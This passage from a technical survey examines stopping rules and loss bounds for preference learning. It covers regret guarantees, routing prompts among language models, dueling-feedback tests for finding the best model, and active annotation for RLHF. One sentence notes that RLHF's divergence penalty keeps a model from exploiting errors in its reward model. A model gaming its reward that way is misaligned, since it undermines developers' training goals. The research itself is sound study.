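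The user fixes the number of rounds at the start, so the guarantee applies to a given number of queries and does not determine when to stop. The paper does provide part of a stopping test: a region that, with high probability, contains the true reward weights in every round at once. For any single rival policy, a learner could easily compute the largest loss within that region. It would then have to find the worst rival, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that maximising a closely related quantity is intractable even when the states can be listed in a table. Their own method avoids that problem but assumes a training program that reliably gets within a chosen distance of the best policy. In practice they use an ordinary deep learning method, which does not guarantee this.

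A second version of the algorithm reduces the person's work by asking for comparisons in batches. It collects recordings until their expected information gain reaches a set threshold, then asks about the most informative pairs. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, again with computer-generated answers, this version needed far fewer comparisons than asking in every round. Its proof covers the total regret over all the policies tried, so it doesn't certify the last one.

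*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) also bounds total regret, proving that it grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, under stated conditions, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the learning lasts. If the total is at most C after T rounds, the average loss per round is at most C/T. Somebody who knew C could use this to choose T, but the calculation doesn't use the answers a particular person gives.

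### Routing prompts to the best model

The long search is unnecessary when there are only a few policies to choose from. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) study a system that sends each prompt to one of several language models. The system learns which model suits which kind of prompt from comparisons between two responses, made by people or another language model. The paper proves that the expected loss after T comparisons shrinks as 1/√T, so halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons. It also proves that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

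This guarantee, too, is for a fixed budget, and it holds on average over possible data sets, so a particular run may do worse. A test that runs during learning would be easy to add. With five models and eight categories of prompt, a learner could draw 1,000 sets of scores from a posterior, take the highest score in each category as the best possible, and compute its loss bound in well under a second.

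Such a bound might also change which questions to ask. Roy and colleagues' method compares two models more often the closer they are to a tie. A pair at 50/50 gets 2.8 times as many comparisons as one at 90/10, even if both models in the tied pair are clearly worse than a third. Roy and colleagues suggest dropping clearly inferior models as a future improvement. A learner with a loss threshold would drop them from the start, since no answer about them could change which model it chooses.

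On a benchmark of 80 questions, the routing policy agreed with nearly 80% of preferences after 100 comparisons, while uniform sampling did little better than guessing. On newer data for five leading models, both methods were still close to guessing after 300 comparisons. Roy and colleagues suspect that the models have become too similar for broad categories to separate them. If people prefer each model between 48% and 52% of the time, picking the wrong one loses at most 0.08, and a loss rule could correctly end the comparisons. But if one model is much better at some prompts within a category and much worse at others, the bound would be just as low even though finer routing could still gain a lot.

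*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) gives a stopping test that runs after every comparison, for the related problem of finding the one language model that beats each of the others more than half the time. For each rival, the test calculates a ratio that measures how much better the results so far fit the leading model being best than that rival being best. The comparisons stop when every ratio is high enough to keep the chance of a wrong verdict at or below a chosen value, such as 5%.

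That limits the chance of error regardless of how much loss the error would cause, so near-ties need as many questions as they did with the two routes. If one of two equally expensive models wins 51% of the time, their lower bound is an average of about 8,000 comparisons to avoid a loss of only 0.04.

Gharat and colleagues also report a case that no reward function can describe. On a set of image tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash usually beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which usually beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which usually beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. A Bradley–Terry model has to rank the three, so a loss computed from it will treat at least one of these preferences as noise.

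### Training language models on human feedback

We found no published case in which a developer stopped collecting human feedback for a language model because a bound on policy loss had fallen below a threshold, though companies may have done so without publishing it. Liu and colleagues describe active learning for RLHF as a way to use a limited annotation budget well. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) describes the general procedure as retraining "until a stopping criterion is met", without specifying the criterion.

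Most work has aimed to reduce the number of labels needed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat ordinary data sets with as little as a sixth of the annotations. Its new methods favour pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in quality, because such pairs make better training material. Roy and colleagues, by contrast, prefer near-ties.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) has the closest thing to a stopping rule. A language model labels all the comparisons, a reward model trained on those labels identifies the labels most likely to be wrong, and people correct them. The rounds end when the labels reach the desired agreement with human judgment or the budget runs out. This took 6–7% of the usual human effort on two data sets. Agreement is a sensible target for a data set, but it shares a weakness with the validation rule for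 robots, because a wrong label about a dangerous answer counts the same as one about a clumsy sentence.

A loss bound for a language model is less far-fetched than 59 separate training runs make it sound. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty of τ times the model's divergence from a reference model, to stop it drifting into odd responses that exploit errors in the reward model. Liu and colleagues give the formula for the best policy under this penalty. It follows that the best achievable score for a prompt is

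τ·ln(average of exp(r/τ))

where r is the reward and the average runs over the reference model's responses. A developer could estimate this for every sampled reward function from one set of responses, without training any new policies. Subtracting the current model's own score, penalty included, gives the loss.

The estimate tends to be too low, which is the dangerous direction. Suppose τ is 1, and the reference model writes an excellent response with a reward of 10 once in 1,000 tries and otherwise gets 0. The best achievable score is about 3.1, but a sample of 100 responses misses the excellent one 90% of the time, making the estimate 0. The prompts and responses also have to come from the model's actual use. A bound computed on last year's prompts might not cover the ones where the new model does badly.

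The hardest question may be whose loss to limit. The delivery robot has one owner, but thousands of people may label data for a language model. Suppose 70% of them prefer response A by 1 and the other 30% prefer response B by 5, with β = 1. A would win 51% of comparisons, so a single reward model trained on all the answers would score A about 0.06 higher. With enough data, the bound on the loss from choosing A would fall to zero, even though A is worse by 0.8 on average across the same people and the minority loses 5 every time. Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be an average, a subgroup or each individual. A developer would have to decide that before choosing ε, and would need to know who gave which answer.
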